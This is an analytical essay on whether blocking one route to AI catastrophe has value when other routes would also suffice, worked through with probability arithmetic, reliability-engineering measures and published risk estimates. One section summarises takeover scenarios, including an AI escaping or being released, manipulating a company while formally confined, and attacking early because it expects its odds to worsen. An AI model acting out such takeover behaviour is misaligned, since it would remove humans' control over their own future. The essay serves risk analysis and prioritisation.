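# The value of blocking one route to AI catastrophe when other routes would suffice

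## The argument that blocking one route changes little

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe several *routes* to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and lasting. Each route is a causal path that would be enough by itself to cause catastrophe. Much practical work on AI safety aims at a single route. Alignment researchers try to give AI systems the goals people want them to have, while biosecurity specialists try to keep dangerous viruses from people who would misuse them. But if several routes would each suffice, closing one may barely reduce the total danger. Some people conclude that effort should go instead to measures that act on every route, such as slowing AI development or strengthening the institutions that govern it.

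### The main kinds of route

In a takeover by misaligned AI, systems whose goals conflict with human interests gain control and keep it. Barnett and Scher (2025) regard this as the default result if anyone soon builds superintelligence, AI much better than human experts at every kind of thinking. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

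People can misuse an AI system that obeys them. The scientist Michael Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a very capable system for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola (*ASI existential risk*, 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

A small group could also use AI to seize power. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, points out that AI systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used them against its opponents (*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). Bales (2025) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so this outcome belongs on the list even if nobody dies.

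War between great powers is another route, since a nuclear state might strike early for fear that AI will soon make its arsenal useless. Humans could also lose influence gradually, without any attack, as companies and governments hand one function after another to AI until people depend on systems they no longer direct.

AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* makes explicit that different arguments support different items on such lists, so finding a machine takeover far-fetched is not a reason to dismiss engineered pandemics.

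### The argument in premises

*Targeted work* lowers the probability of one route. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker cannot simply buy the parts of a virus, targets misuse. A *cross-cutting intervention* lowers the probability of many routes at once. The standard example is slowing down AI, which covers more than a ban. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a general slowdown in progress, as might follow a decline in funding, and a shift of effort between kinds of AI work.

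With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several routes would each suffice for catastrophe.
2. Closing one of them leaves the others as likely as before.
3. So closing one route does little for the overall survival probability, the chance that no route leads to catastrophe within the period in question.
4. So targeted work has a low marginal value: one more piece of it, given everything else that people are doing, adds little to survival.
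5. A cross-cutting intervention lowers all the routes together and so escapes this problem.
6. So effort should move from targeted work to cross-cutting interventions.

An opponent can reject almost any step. Someone who rejects step 1 may hold that a single route carries nearly all the danger, so closing it would remove nearly all the danger. Step 2 is a factual claim about how routes affect one another, and it could be wrong in either direction. For example, Barak warns that keeping the best models for governments and trusted parties may reduce misuse while concentrating power.

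The inference to step 3 depends on how likely the other routes are. It also leaves out time. If people block a route that would have led to catastrophe in 2030, and another route leads to one in 2045, they have gained fifteen years. Step 4 can fail because a small gain is worth having when it takes few resources, or because two efforts can achieve much more in combination than either would alone. Step 4 also depends on whether we are judging one person's contribution or the combined effect of everyone's work. As for step 5, a measure that would act on every route if it worked may be very hard to bring about, and it may carry dangers of its own.

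The argument does correct a real oversight. A planner who gives each possible catastrophe its own budget has no budget for work that helps with all of them. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents a model with this gap. The post acknowledges the gap and suggests that reasoning about possible interventions may be more useful than reasoning about possible catastrophes.

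### Certain and probabilistic overdetermination

A traveller has left her passport at home, and the only train to the airport is not running. Either problem alone would make her miss her flight, so if a friend brings her the passport, she still misses it. Philosophers call an outcome like this *overdetermined* because two or more causes would each bring it about, so removing one does not prevent it.

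This is the certain form of overdetermination, where every route will succeed. Here targeted work on one route gains nothing unless people close all the others too, and the argument is sound as far as step 4. But a broad intervention that reliably stops four routes out of five also gains nothing, because the fifth is still certain to succeed.

The evening before, the traveller might forget her passport, and the train might fail. In this probabilistic form, where each route may succeed, packing the passport is plainly worth the trouble, because it saves the trip whenever she would have forgotten it and the train runs. If the two mishaps are independent, her chance of catching the flight is the chance of escaping one multiplied by the chance of escaping the other. So if trains run nine days in ten, packing the passport keeps nine tenths of the value it would have if trains never failed. If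 they run one day in ten, it keeps one tenth. Knowing that a second route exists therefore settles very little without knowing the chance of escaping it.

People can easily go from saying that another route would probably lead to catastrophe to saying that it certainly would. "Something else would get us anyway" is the second claim, and even very pessimistic writers on AI do not usually make it.

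### From one story to many

Much of the earlier discussion of AI risk focused on a single story. A research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's; it becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala conceded to critics that a story with so many specific details is open to attack. But he replied that it is one of many that could happen, any of which could have bad consequences.

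Sotala found alternatives by varying the parts of the story in which a single superintelligent AI escapes and takes over the world. An AI might not need superintelligence, only enough skill in cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its owners could release it for profit or because they trusted it. Or it might stay formally confined while a company followed all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. If there were several AIs, one might attack despite poor odds because it predicted that its odds would only get worse. An attack could also fall well short of world domination and still pass Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk, ten million deaths.

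This list weakens the case for targeted work less than it seems to. Nearly all of Sotala's variants involve an AI whose goals conflict with human ones, so successful alignment research would address most of them at once. Research on confining an AI would help less, since it does nothing in scenarios where the owners release the AI themselves. Whether work counts as targeted or cross-cutting therefore depends on how finely one divides the routes. Alignment is cross-cutting if the list contains only takeover scenarios, but targeted if it also includes war and dictatorship. Any line of work can look ineffective if one route is split into twenty and the work is credited with blocking only one of them.

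### Soares's list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2022) put the chance of ruin above 90% "in our lifetimes" and gave a long list, in three groups, of things that have to go right for humanity to survive.

One group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be some way to use early AGI to prevent the world's destruction. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not blunder in ways that stop it. Another group concerns technical alignment. Researchers must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study. The last group concerns the organisation that builds AGI first. Its managers must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and its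 staff must avoid quarrels and leaks that would spread the technology to others.

These items are conditions for avoiding one route, takeover by misaligned AI, rather than separate routes as defined above. Soares left misuse out of the 90% figure because he expected it to be more manageable once the rest had gone well. But the same logic applies, because when survival requires every item on a list, the others can still go wrong after one is fixed.

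Soares conceded that some items can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries. He also conceded that the items are correlated. A humanity competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He took little comfort from this after watching the US government handle Covid.

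An estimate of how likely catastrophe is does not show where effort would be useful. The same 90% could come from one route, in which case closing it would remove all the danger, or from a dozen independent routes at about 17.5% each, in which case closing one would raise the chance of survival from roughly 10% to roughly 12%. Two people could therefore agree with Soares's total and give a funder opposite advice. The total also does not show how far money or talent could shift any of the underlying probabilities.

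Other writers object to the list-making itself. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a *disjunctive* model as one in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as each condition. In a *conjunctive* model, the conditions must all occur together, so the disaster is at most as probable as each. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* applies the conjunctive model to the first AGI, which would cause doom only if several things all happened. None of them is implausible, but the estimated probability of all of them happening is 5.25%.

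The 5.25% is far below 90%, although it covers only the first AGI, and later systems would bring further chances of catastrophe. The disagreement is more about numbers than logic. In the mixed case given on the EA Forum, disaster follows if C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. Each alternative route can thus require several conditions, any of which may fail. The more doubtful conditions a route requires, the less likely it is, and the further the world is from certain overdetermination.

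### Recent statements of the many-routes view

Barnett and Scher name four core risks and rate four possible futures on each. In a halt, governments jointly stop frontier AI development until it is safe to resume. In a US national project, the US government races to build and control the most advanced systems. In the "light touch" future, private companies are in charge, roughly as in 2025. Under a threat of sabotage, rival states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them.

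| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with something like a stable global dictatorship. The row for the national project illustrates the many-routes argument, because central control keeps dangerous models away from terrorists but leaves the other three risks high. Only the halt is rated low on three of the four risks.

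The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each future. Each rating applies once that future has arrived, so it does not measure how much a year of campaigning or treaty design would raise the chance of a halt. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. They favour it mainly as the best way to reduce the risk of losing control, and argue that its benefits against other dangers give people who doubt that risk a reason to support preparations too.

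Nielsen comes closer to asserting step 6 outright. He thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence gives to whoever wields it, whether people or machines, so controlling the machines leaves the main problem unsolved. He would ask whether a project makes AI companies more central or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence, and he thinks the second is nearly always the better contribution at the margin. Overdetermination is only part of his case, because he also believes that alignment work speeds up AI. He acknowledges that he cannot see a complete path by which the broader effort succeeds.

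Barak accepts a similar list of dangers but reaches a different conclusion. Among the directions that would help in most scenarios, he puts technical safety and alignment first, because he thinks governments need AI they can trust for oversight and everything else. He also wants stronger defences across society. He is doubtful about a pause, because companies might compete even harder for customers during one and intrusive verification could itself concentrate power.

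Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be through what he calls a "hot mess", a pile-up of troubles with no single cause. In this scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, a moderate-sized terrorist attack leads to panicked restrictions, development goes secret, and two great powers begin to fear each other's hidden systems. This is nearly the opposite of overdetermination. If the catastrophe needs several of these failures at once, preventing one might avert it, and targeted work would be worth more than the many-routes argument implies. Barak does not draw that conclusion, and it would not hold if another trouble could easily replace the one prevented.

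## Calculating what removing one route gains

To tell whether a total like Soares's 90% comes from one large danger or from a dozen, a planner needs a probability for each route and some idea of how likely the routes are to occur together. The remaining arithmetic is short, and most mistakes happen before it, when people combine probabilities that measure different things.

### What each probability has to measure

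All the figures in the calculation have to refer to the same outcome, but published figures often do not. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers studies of human extinction, global catastrophe and the collapse of civilisation, as well as some that do not specify the severity. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and another gives 5% for extinction by AI. Adding these figures would be a mistake, because billions of people would survive the pandemic and an AI could still kill them. The figures also have to cover the same period, since a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2035 is more urgent than a 5% chance by 2100.

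In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives a chance of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. It is unclear which routes to catastrophe his figure covers. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that it might cover only AI systems that do not try to do what their operators want, or it might also cover systems that obey a malicious operator, that try to obey and make a catastrophic mistake, or that upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect. Ord mentions deliberate misuse as a further threat but does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes it, so a planner who adds a separate figure for misuse to Ord's may count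 misuse twice. Ord also says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for this one.

The probability of a route is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether the other routes are open. A route's *stand-alone probability* is the chance that it would lead to catastrophe if every other route were closed. Its *first-cause probability* is the chance that it causes catastrophe before any other route does, with all the others still open.

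Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 60% chance of ending civilisation in the 2030s, and if it doesn't, misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over in the 2040s. Nothing comes before the pandemic, so its stand-alone and first-cause probabilities are both 60%. The takeover has a stand-alone probability of 50%, but it can come first only in the 40% of cases where the pandemic doesn't end civilisation, so its first-cause probability is 20%. The total chance of catastrophe is 80%.

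A planner might see a table listing "pandemic 60%, AI takeover 20%" and want to know how much preventing the pandemic would reduce the total risk. If she takes the 20% for a stand-alone probability, she will conclude that the total risk would fall from 80% to 20%. It would fall only to 50%, because a takeover could then happen in all the futures where the pandemic would have come first. She would therefore credit pandemic work with a gain of 60 percentage points instead of 30, and would think of AI takeover as the minor problem.

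Adding up the listed probabilities can show which kind they are. First-cause probabilities sum exactly to the total chance of catastrophe, because only one route can come first. Stand-alone probabilities can sum to more than 100%, as they do here. If the routes are independent and the total chance is only a few per cent, the two kinds of figure are nearly equal, so the distinction matters little. With larger totals, converting one kind into the other depends on when each route would cause a catastrophe. Demographers use cause-deleted life tables for this kind of conversion.

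### The general rule

We can sort the possible futures for the period by which routes would lead to catastrophe if no other route did so first. In some futures, no route would, and people survive whatever the planner does. In others, the route she is working on would not lead to catastrophe but another would, so blocking hers makes no difference. If her route and at least one other would lead to catastrophe, blocking hers changes the cause without preventing the catastrophe. Blocking her route prevents catastrophe only in futures where that route would lead to one and no other would.

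The chance of such a future is the route's *pivotal probability*, and it equals the gain from closing the route. With A for the chosen route:

- survival probability before closing A = P(neither A nor any other route strikes)
- survival probability after closing A = P(no other route strikes)
- gain = the difference = P(A strikes and no other route does)

This relies on step 2 of the argument, the claim that closing one route leaves the others as likely as before. It does not require the routes to be independent.

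Independence does make the sum easier. Two routes are independent if knowing whether one would strike is no help in predicting the other. The chance of escaping them all is then a simple product, as it was for the traveller's two mishaps. If the stand-alone probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

survival probability = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

gain from closing route 1 = p₁ × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

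So closing a route reduces the total risk by that route's stand-alone probability multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others. In the example above, closing the pandemic route reduces the risk by 60% × 50%, which is the same 30 points.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, treat the same product as the quantity to maximise. They contrast existential risks with more ordinary ones, where the harms add up and a second disaster still matters a great deal. After one existential catastrophe, it matters much less which others also happen.

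### Five routes at 50% and five at 2%

If each of five independent routes has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of surviving all five is about 3.1%, the same as getting heads five times in a row. The table shows how the chance of survival changes as people close the routes one by one, both in this case and with five routes at 2% each.

| Routes closed | Survival (50% each) | Gain from last closure | Survival (2% each) | Gain from last closure |
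|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | – | 90.4% | – |
| 1 | 6.25% | 3.1 points | 92.2% | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 12.5% | 6.25 points | 94.1% | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5 points | 96.0% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 25 points | 98.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 100% | 50 points | 100% | 2.0 points |

The 50% columns best support the argument that blocking one route changes little. Closing a route gains 50 points if it is the only one, but only about 3 if four others remain open. The last of the five closures gains sixteen times as much as the first for the same work, which is a reason to close several routes if one closes any.

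Even a 3.1-point gain in survival probability saves about 250 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. It is also larger than the 1.8-point gain from the first closure in the 2% columns.

The argument barely applies in the 2% columns. The total risk there is 9.6%, close to the 10% sum of the five figures, and closing one route gains 92% of what it would gain if the other routes did not exist.

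Even without a breakdown by route, an estimate of the total risk limits how much the other routes can reduce the value of closing one. If the routes are independent, closing one keeps a share of its stand-alone value equal to the chance of escaping all the others, which can't be lower than the chance of escaping every route. If the total risk is 20%, closing any route therefore keeps at least 80% of its stand-alone value. Closing a route could keep less than a tenth of that value only if catastrophe were more than 90% likely, as Soares thought it was. Someone who puts the total at 20% and also says "something else would get us anyway" is being inconsistent, unless they think the routes tend to occur together.

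### Ord's appendix and the exchange between Grilo and Elga

When Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, presented the 2025 paper on the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo replied that its example was unrealistic. The example used three catastrophes with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a 0.0774% chance of survival. Grilo thought the real chance of surviving near-term extinction risks was close to 100%. In that case one can add up the reductions in each risk and, leaving aside diminishing returns, spend all the money wherever a dollar removes the most percentage points of risk.

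Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero, and noted that Ord had made this point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. But Elga also cites the appendix for the contrasting point that the best way to spend a budget depends on how likely people already are to survive each risk. *A critique of The Precipice* finds much wrong with the book's chapter on comparing risks, but calls Ord's mathematical treatment of combined risks "very solid".

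At moderate levels of risk, the correction is too small to affect anyone's budget, as the critique's own example shows. In that example, the chance of extinction is 1 in 6 from rogue AI and 1 in 100,000 from an asteroid. The stated conclusion is that eliminating the first risk is worth at least 17,000 times as much as eliminating the second, which is roughly the ratio of the two probabilities. If the risks are independent, the ratio of the gains is about 20,000, because rogue AI would undo a sixth of the benefit of stopping the asteroid.

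Grilo then went further and argued that the risks need not be very close to zero, since 10% is low enough. If two risks have survival probabilities s₁ and s₂, and work raises them by small amounts x and y, the overall gain is

x × s₂ + y × s₁ + x × y

When s₁ and s₂ are both at least 90%, this is roughly x + y, because the last term is tiny. Elga replied that raising the first survival probability by a small x gains x × s₂, while raising the second by the same amount gains x × s₁, so the first gain is s₂/s₁ times the second. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, improving the first gains 10% more than improving the second. With 80% and 99%, it gains about 24% more. He accepted that the difference is modest when both probabilities are above 90%.

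Both of them worked with two risks, and the 10% threshold does not carry over to long lists. With ten independent routes at 10% each, the chance of escaping the other nine is only 39%, so closing one gains 3.9 percentage points instead of 10. The discount depends on the combined risk from all the other routes, which can be large even when each of a dozen dangers is modest. Someone who believes in many small routes may therefore have as good grounds for discounting targeted work as someone who believes in a few big ones.

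### Routes that are not independent

If two routes to catastrophe each have a 50% chance, the gain from closing one depends heavily on how they overlap.

| | Both would strike | Only one would | Neither would | Gain from closing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 points |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Always together | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 points |

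If two routes each have a 50% chance of occurring and never occur together, catastrophe is certain, but it has only one cause in each future, so closing one route prevents it in half of them. If the routes always occur together, half of all futures are safe to begin with, but closing one route saves none of the rest because the other is still open. Work on a single route is therefore useless in the case where the initial odds of survival are best.

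Real routes to catastrophe can be positively or negatively correlated. Keeping powerful models in the hands of one government might make terrorism less likely and dictatorship more likely, so the two would tend to occur in different futures. A race between companies could leave too little time for either alignment research or security, making takeover and misuse likely to occur together. Soares's point about a competent humanity also implies a positive correlation. For given probabilities of each route, a positive correlation makes survival more likely, but with two routes it reduces the gain from removing only one.

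With more than two routes, the effect of correlation is less predictable. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent, with five routes at 20% each, or incompetent, with the same five at 80% each, and that the routes are independent within each kind of world. Each route still has a 50% chance overall, as in the earlier table. But the probability of survival rises from 3.1% to 16.4%, and the gain from closing one route rises from 3.1 points to about 4.2. Correlation concentrates catastrophes in the incompetent world, where closing one route barely helps. In the competent world, catastrophes are less common and quite often involve only one route. The value of closing a route depends on how often it would be the only one to cause a catastrophe, so correlation does not necessarily make targeted work less valuable.

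The above covers only which routes would coincide if nobody intervened. If closing one route made another more or less likely, the rule itself would change.

### Birnbaum importance

Engineers have long faced the same problem when deciding which part of a system to improve. Some systems, called series systems, fail as soon as any part fails. Survival has this structure. Each route corresponds to one part, which fails if that route leads to catastrophe.

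The standard measure goes back to the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives three ways to calculate it for independent parts:

- how fast the reliability of the system rises as the reliability of the part rises
- the reliability of the system with the part certain to work, minus its reliability with the part certain to fail
- the chance that the part is *critical*, meaning that the other parts are in such a state that the system works if this part works and fails if it does not

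In a series system, a part is critical when all the others are working, so its Birnbaum importance is the product of the other parts' reliabilities. For routes to catastrophe, this is the chance of escaping all the other routes. With five routes at 50% each, a route's importance is 6.25%, so cutting its probability from 50% to 40% adds 0.625 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. With five routes at 2% each, the importance is 92%.

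Multiplying the Birnbaum importance by the part's own chance of failing gives what Rausand calls the *improvement potential*, the gain from replacing the part with a perfect one. This is the same quantity as the pivotal probability. For one of the 50% routes, it is 6.25% × 50%, or about 3.1 percentage points. Rausand warns that perfect parts do not exist and suggests calculating the gain from the best part one could realistically get. Likewise, no plausible alignment programme or biosecurity policy will reduce a risk to zero. But if the other routes are held constant, the gain from work on one route is proportional to the reduction in its probability, so halving that probability achieves half the gain of closing the route.

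*TPK4120*, Vatn's (2021) summary of a lecture course, defines a related measure, *criticality importance*, as the chance, given that the system has failed, that a particular part had failed and was critical. For routes, this is the share of catastrophes that closing one route would have prevented. It is about 3% for each of the five routes at 50%, and 19% for each of the five at 2%. Adding up the five shares gives the proportion of catastrophes that only one route would have caused, which is 16% for the 50% routes and 96% for the 2% routes. The remaining 84% and 4% are overdetermined.

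Rausand notes that defining Birnbaum's measure by the rate of change assumes independent parts, so the definition fails if one event can knock out several at once, as when a flood disables a pump and its backup. The University of Oslo's *STK3405* course slides define the measure as the probability that a part is critical and treat independence as a special case. For correlated routes, one should likewise use the general rule and estimate how often this route would strike while no other would, because multiplying separate probabilities will give the wrong answer.

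Rausand describes how engineers start with rough estimates, calculate which parts matter most, and then spend most of the research time getting better data on those parts. Someone deciding how much to discount alignment work could do the same, even though nobody can test a route to extinction the way engineers test pumps. They might find that only one or two of the other routes are likely enough to affect the answer.

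### Percentage points and ratios

Closing one of the five 50% routes would double humanity's chance of survival, from 3.1% to 6.25%, but cut the chance of catastrophe by only about a thirtieth, from 96.9% to 93.75%. An advocate of closing it could truthfully cite the first change, and a critic the second. With the 2% routes, each would cite the other measure, because closing one raises the chance of survival by only about a fiftieth but cuts the chance of catastrophe by almost a fifth.

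Engineers use a ratio similar to the critic's, called *risk reduction worth*, which compares the current chance of failure with the chance if one part were perfect. Rausand's formula gives about 3% for a 50% route and 24% for a 2% route, even though closing the 50% route raises the chance of survival by more percentage points.

Deciding whether to work on removing a route requires knowing how many percentage points this would add to the overall probability of survival. If survival is better than catastrophe by some amount V, raising its probability by 3 points is worth 3% of V, whatever the starting probability. A ratio doesn't give the gain in points unless the starting probability is also known. For example, doubling the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds a hundredth of a point, and a donor needs that figure to compare the work with distributing malaria nets.

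Ratios are useful one step earlier, when the figures describe single routes. Elga and colleagues imagine two catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. One project would raise the first figure to 9%, and another would raise the second to 80%. The first project improves overall survival more, even though it adds 5 points to its figure and the second adds 40. Overall survival is the product of the two probabilities, so the better project is the one that multiplies its figure by more. The first project multiplies its figure by 2.25 and the second by 2. Overall survival therefore rises from 1.6% to 3.6% with the first project, a gain of 2 points, or to 3.2% with the second, a gain of 1.6 points.

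For independent routes, the ratio on a single route is enough to rank projects, and multiplying it by the overall survival probability gives the gain in percentage points, which is needed for budgeting. People do not do this well by instinct. In experiments by Elga and colleagues, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks and gave too little to the ones they were least likely to survive. The researchers suggest that decision makers should stop comparing individual projects by how much each reduces its own risk. It may be better to show them complete plans for the whole budget, each labelled with how much it reduces the chance of any catastrophe.

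## Weighting routes that are unequal or uncertain

Suppose three independent routes have stand-alone probabilities of 60%, 10% and 5%. The chance of avoiding all three is 40% × 90% × 95%, or 34.2%.

| Route closed | Survival afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | – |
| The 60% route | 85.5% | 51.3 points |
| The 10% route | 38.0% | 3.8 points |
| The 5% route | 36.0% | 1.8 points |

The 60% route is six times as likely to cause catastrophe as the 10% route, but closing it raises the chance of survival more than thirteen times as much. The gain from closing an independent route equals the current chance of survival multiplied by the route's odds, which are its chance of causing catastrophe divided by its chance of not causing it. The odds are 1.5 for the 60% route and about 0.11 for the 10% route.

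The claim that closing one route changes little is badly wrong for the 60% route here, but reasonable for the other two. Closing the 60% route keeps 85.5% of the value it would have if that were the only route, while closing either of the others keeps less than 40%. Even cutting the 60% route to about 55.6% gains as much as eliminating the 10% route.

A commenter in a 2024 forum discussion of misuse and misalignment took a different view, arguing that which of two extinction-level problems is worse does not matter when allocating attention, because nobody gets a second try with a better allocation. In the commenter's view, it matters only that each problem is significant, so people have to address both.

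The sizes of the routes matter more because nobody gets a second try. People with only one attempt can't correct a poor division of effort after it fails, so they have to rely on their estimates. If a team could cut the probability of any one route by a tenth, it would gain 5.1 points by working on the 60% route and 0.4 by working on the 10% route. The commenter is right that a route shouldn't be neglected just because it is the smaller danger. Once someone has closed the 60% route, closing the 10% route gains 9.5 points instead of 3.8, and work on a small route may also take little effort.

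The same commenter added that preventing misuse becomes important if alignment is very easy but doesn't help if alignment is hard. That is a claim about relative size after all, and a further problem is that nobody knows how hard alignment is.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose a planner is 80% confident that the world is harsh, meaning each of five routes has a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe. She gives the other 20% to a milder world, where the first route has a 30% chance and the other four have a 5% chance each. Within each world, the routes are independent.

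| | Harsh world | Milder world |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 80% | 20% |
| Survival now | 0.001% | 57.0% |
| Survival with the first route closed | 0.01% | 81.5% |
| Gain in that world | 0.009 points | 24.4 points |
| Gain weighted by credence | 0.007 points | 4.9 points |

Closing the first route gains about 4.9 points overall, nearly all of it from the milder world, which she thinks unlikely. She and her colleagues could therefore disagree about whether to put the harsh world's routes at 90% or 99% without visibly changing the value of this work. Lowering her credence in the milder world from 20% to 10%, however, would halve it.

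The planner's uncertainty about the world links the routes, so they can't be treated as independent. Learning that one route would strike is evidence that the world is harsh, in which case the others would probably strike too. Averaging each route's probability over the two worlds first gives 78% for the first route and 73% for each of the others. Multiplying as if the routes were independent then gives 0.4 points, about a twelfth of the correct answer.

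As with the competent and incompetent worlds, this link can lower or raise the gain, depending on the number of routes. If each world had only its first two routes, closing the first would gain 12.9 points, less than the 21.1 for independent routes with the same average probabilities, because linked routes tend to fail together. With three routes the link makes little difference (6.1 points against 5.7), and with five it raises the gain.

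### Planning for the worlds where the work counts

When the planner is choosing which single route to close, she should more or less act as if the milder world were the real one. Nothing she does to one route matters much in the harsh world, so she loses very little by ignoring that possibility.

Whether she can ignore the harsh world depends on what she is choosing between. She can ignore it when weighing work on one route, but not when weighing a measure that would halve the probability of every route, because that measure would gain about 4.0 points through the harsh world and another 4.0 through the milder one.

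People may also be tempted to assume whatever makes their own work important. An alignment researcher may plan for worlds where someone else prevents engineered pandemics, and a biosecurity specialist may plan for worlds where alignment turns out to be easy. Both can be sensible, but advertising the gain as 24.4 points is misleading when the milder world has only a 20% chance of being real. The discount also grows quickly as people add assumptions. A plan that relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of holding, applies in about 3% of futures.

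Some plans cause harm if their assumptions are wrong. Suppose a laboratory publishes a safety technique that also makes AI more capable, assuming its rivals will behave responsibly. If they don't, publishing makes things worse, and the laboratory has to count that harm in full.

One protection is to state the assumed conditions. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted his plans by how much political will exists. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years of lead time, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan D is for a small team inside a company that gives it little support and limited computing power. A researcher can work on Plan D without predicting that cooperation will fail, and anyone assessing the work can assign their own probability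 to the conditions it needs.

### Published estimates by route

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a split in a 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% consisted of:

- 22% for AI takeover
- 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism
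- 15% for other failures during rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments

These figures add up exactly to the total, so they divide the bad futures among causes and are not stand-alone probabilities. Closing the takeover route would prevent takeover in the 22% of futures assigned to it, but some of those futures would then go wrong in another way. Assuming the routes are independent, the gain is about 15 percentage points if takeover always comes before the other dangers and the full 22 if it always comes after them.

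By Christiano's figures, takeover accounts for a little under half of the danger, and no single route dominates. Around the same time, a group of forecasters attributed roughly four fifths of AI risk to takeover, which would make it the dominant route. Two donors could therefore agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about alignment work because they trusted different forecasters.

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. His estimates also account for the work he expects people to do. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance of AI takeover at about 50% with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. A route may therefore have a low estimate because many people are already working to block it, and it would be a mistake to cut that work because the estimate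 is low.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030, both under business as usual and in a scenario where governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives four of the risks they judged most severe.

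| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The second column shows roughly how far the experts thought each risk could fall, a figure most published estimates leave out. But Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether a larger reduction meant that the risk was easier to reduce or just that it started higher.

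A planner can't put these percentages into the survival formula because they include outcomes far short of extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

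The risks also overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics is more a cause of other failures than a separate route. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and the other six at least 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be at least 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

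Some writers decline to give numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how each route could lead to disaster and where people could interrupt it, but do not estimate the probability of extinction. They agree that blocking a necessary step in one route lowers the risk from that route, and that claims about overall risk require examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states more bluntly that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

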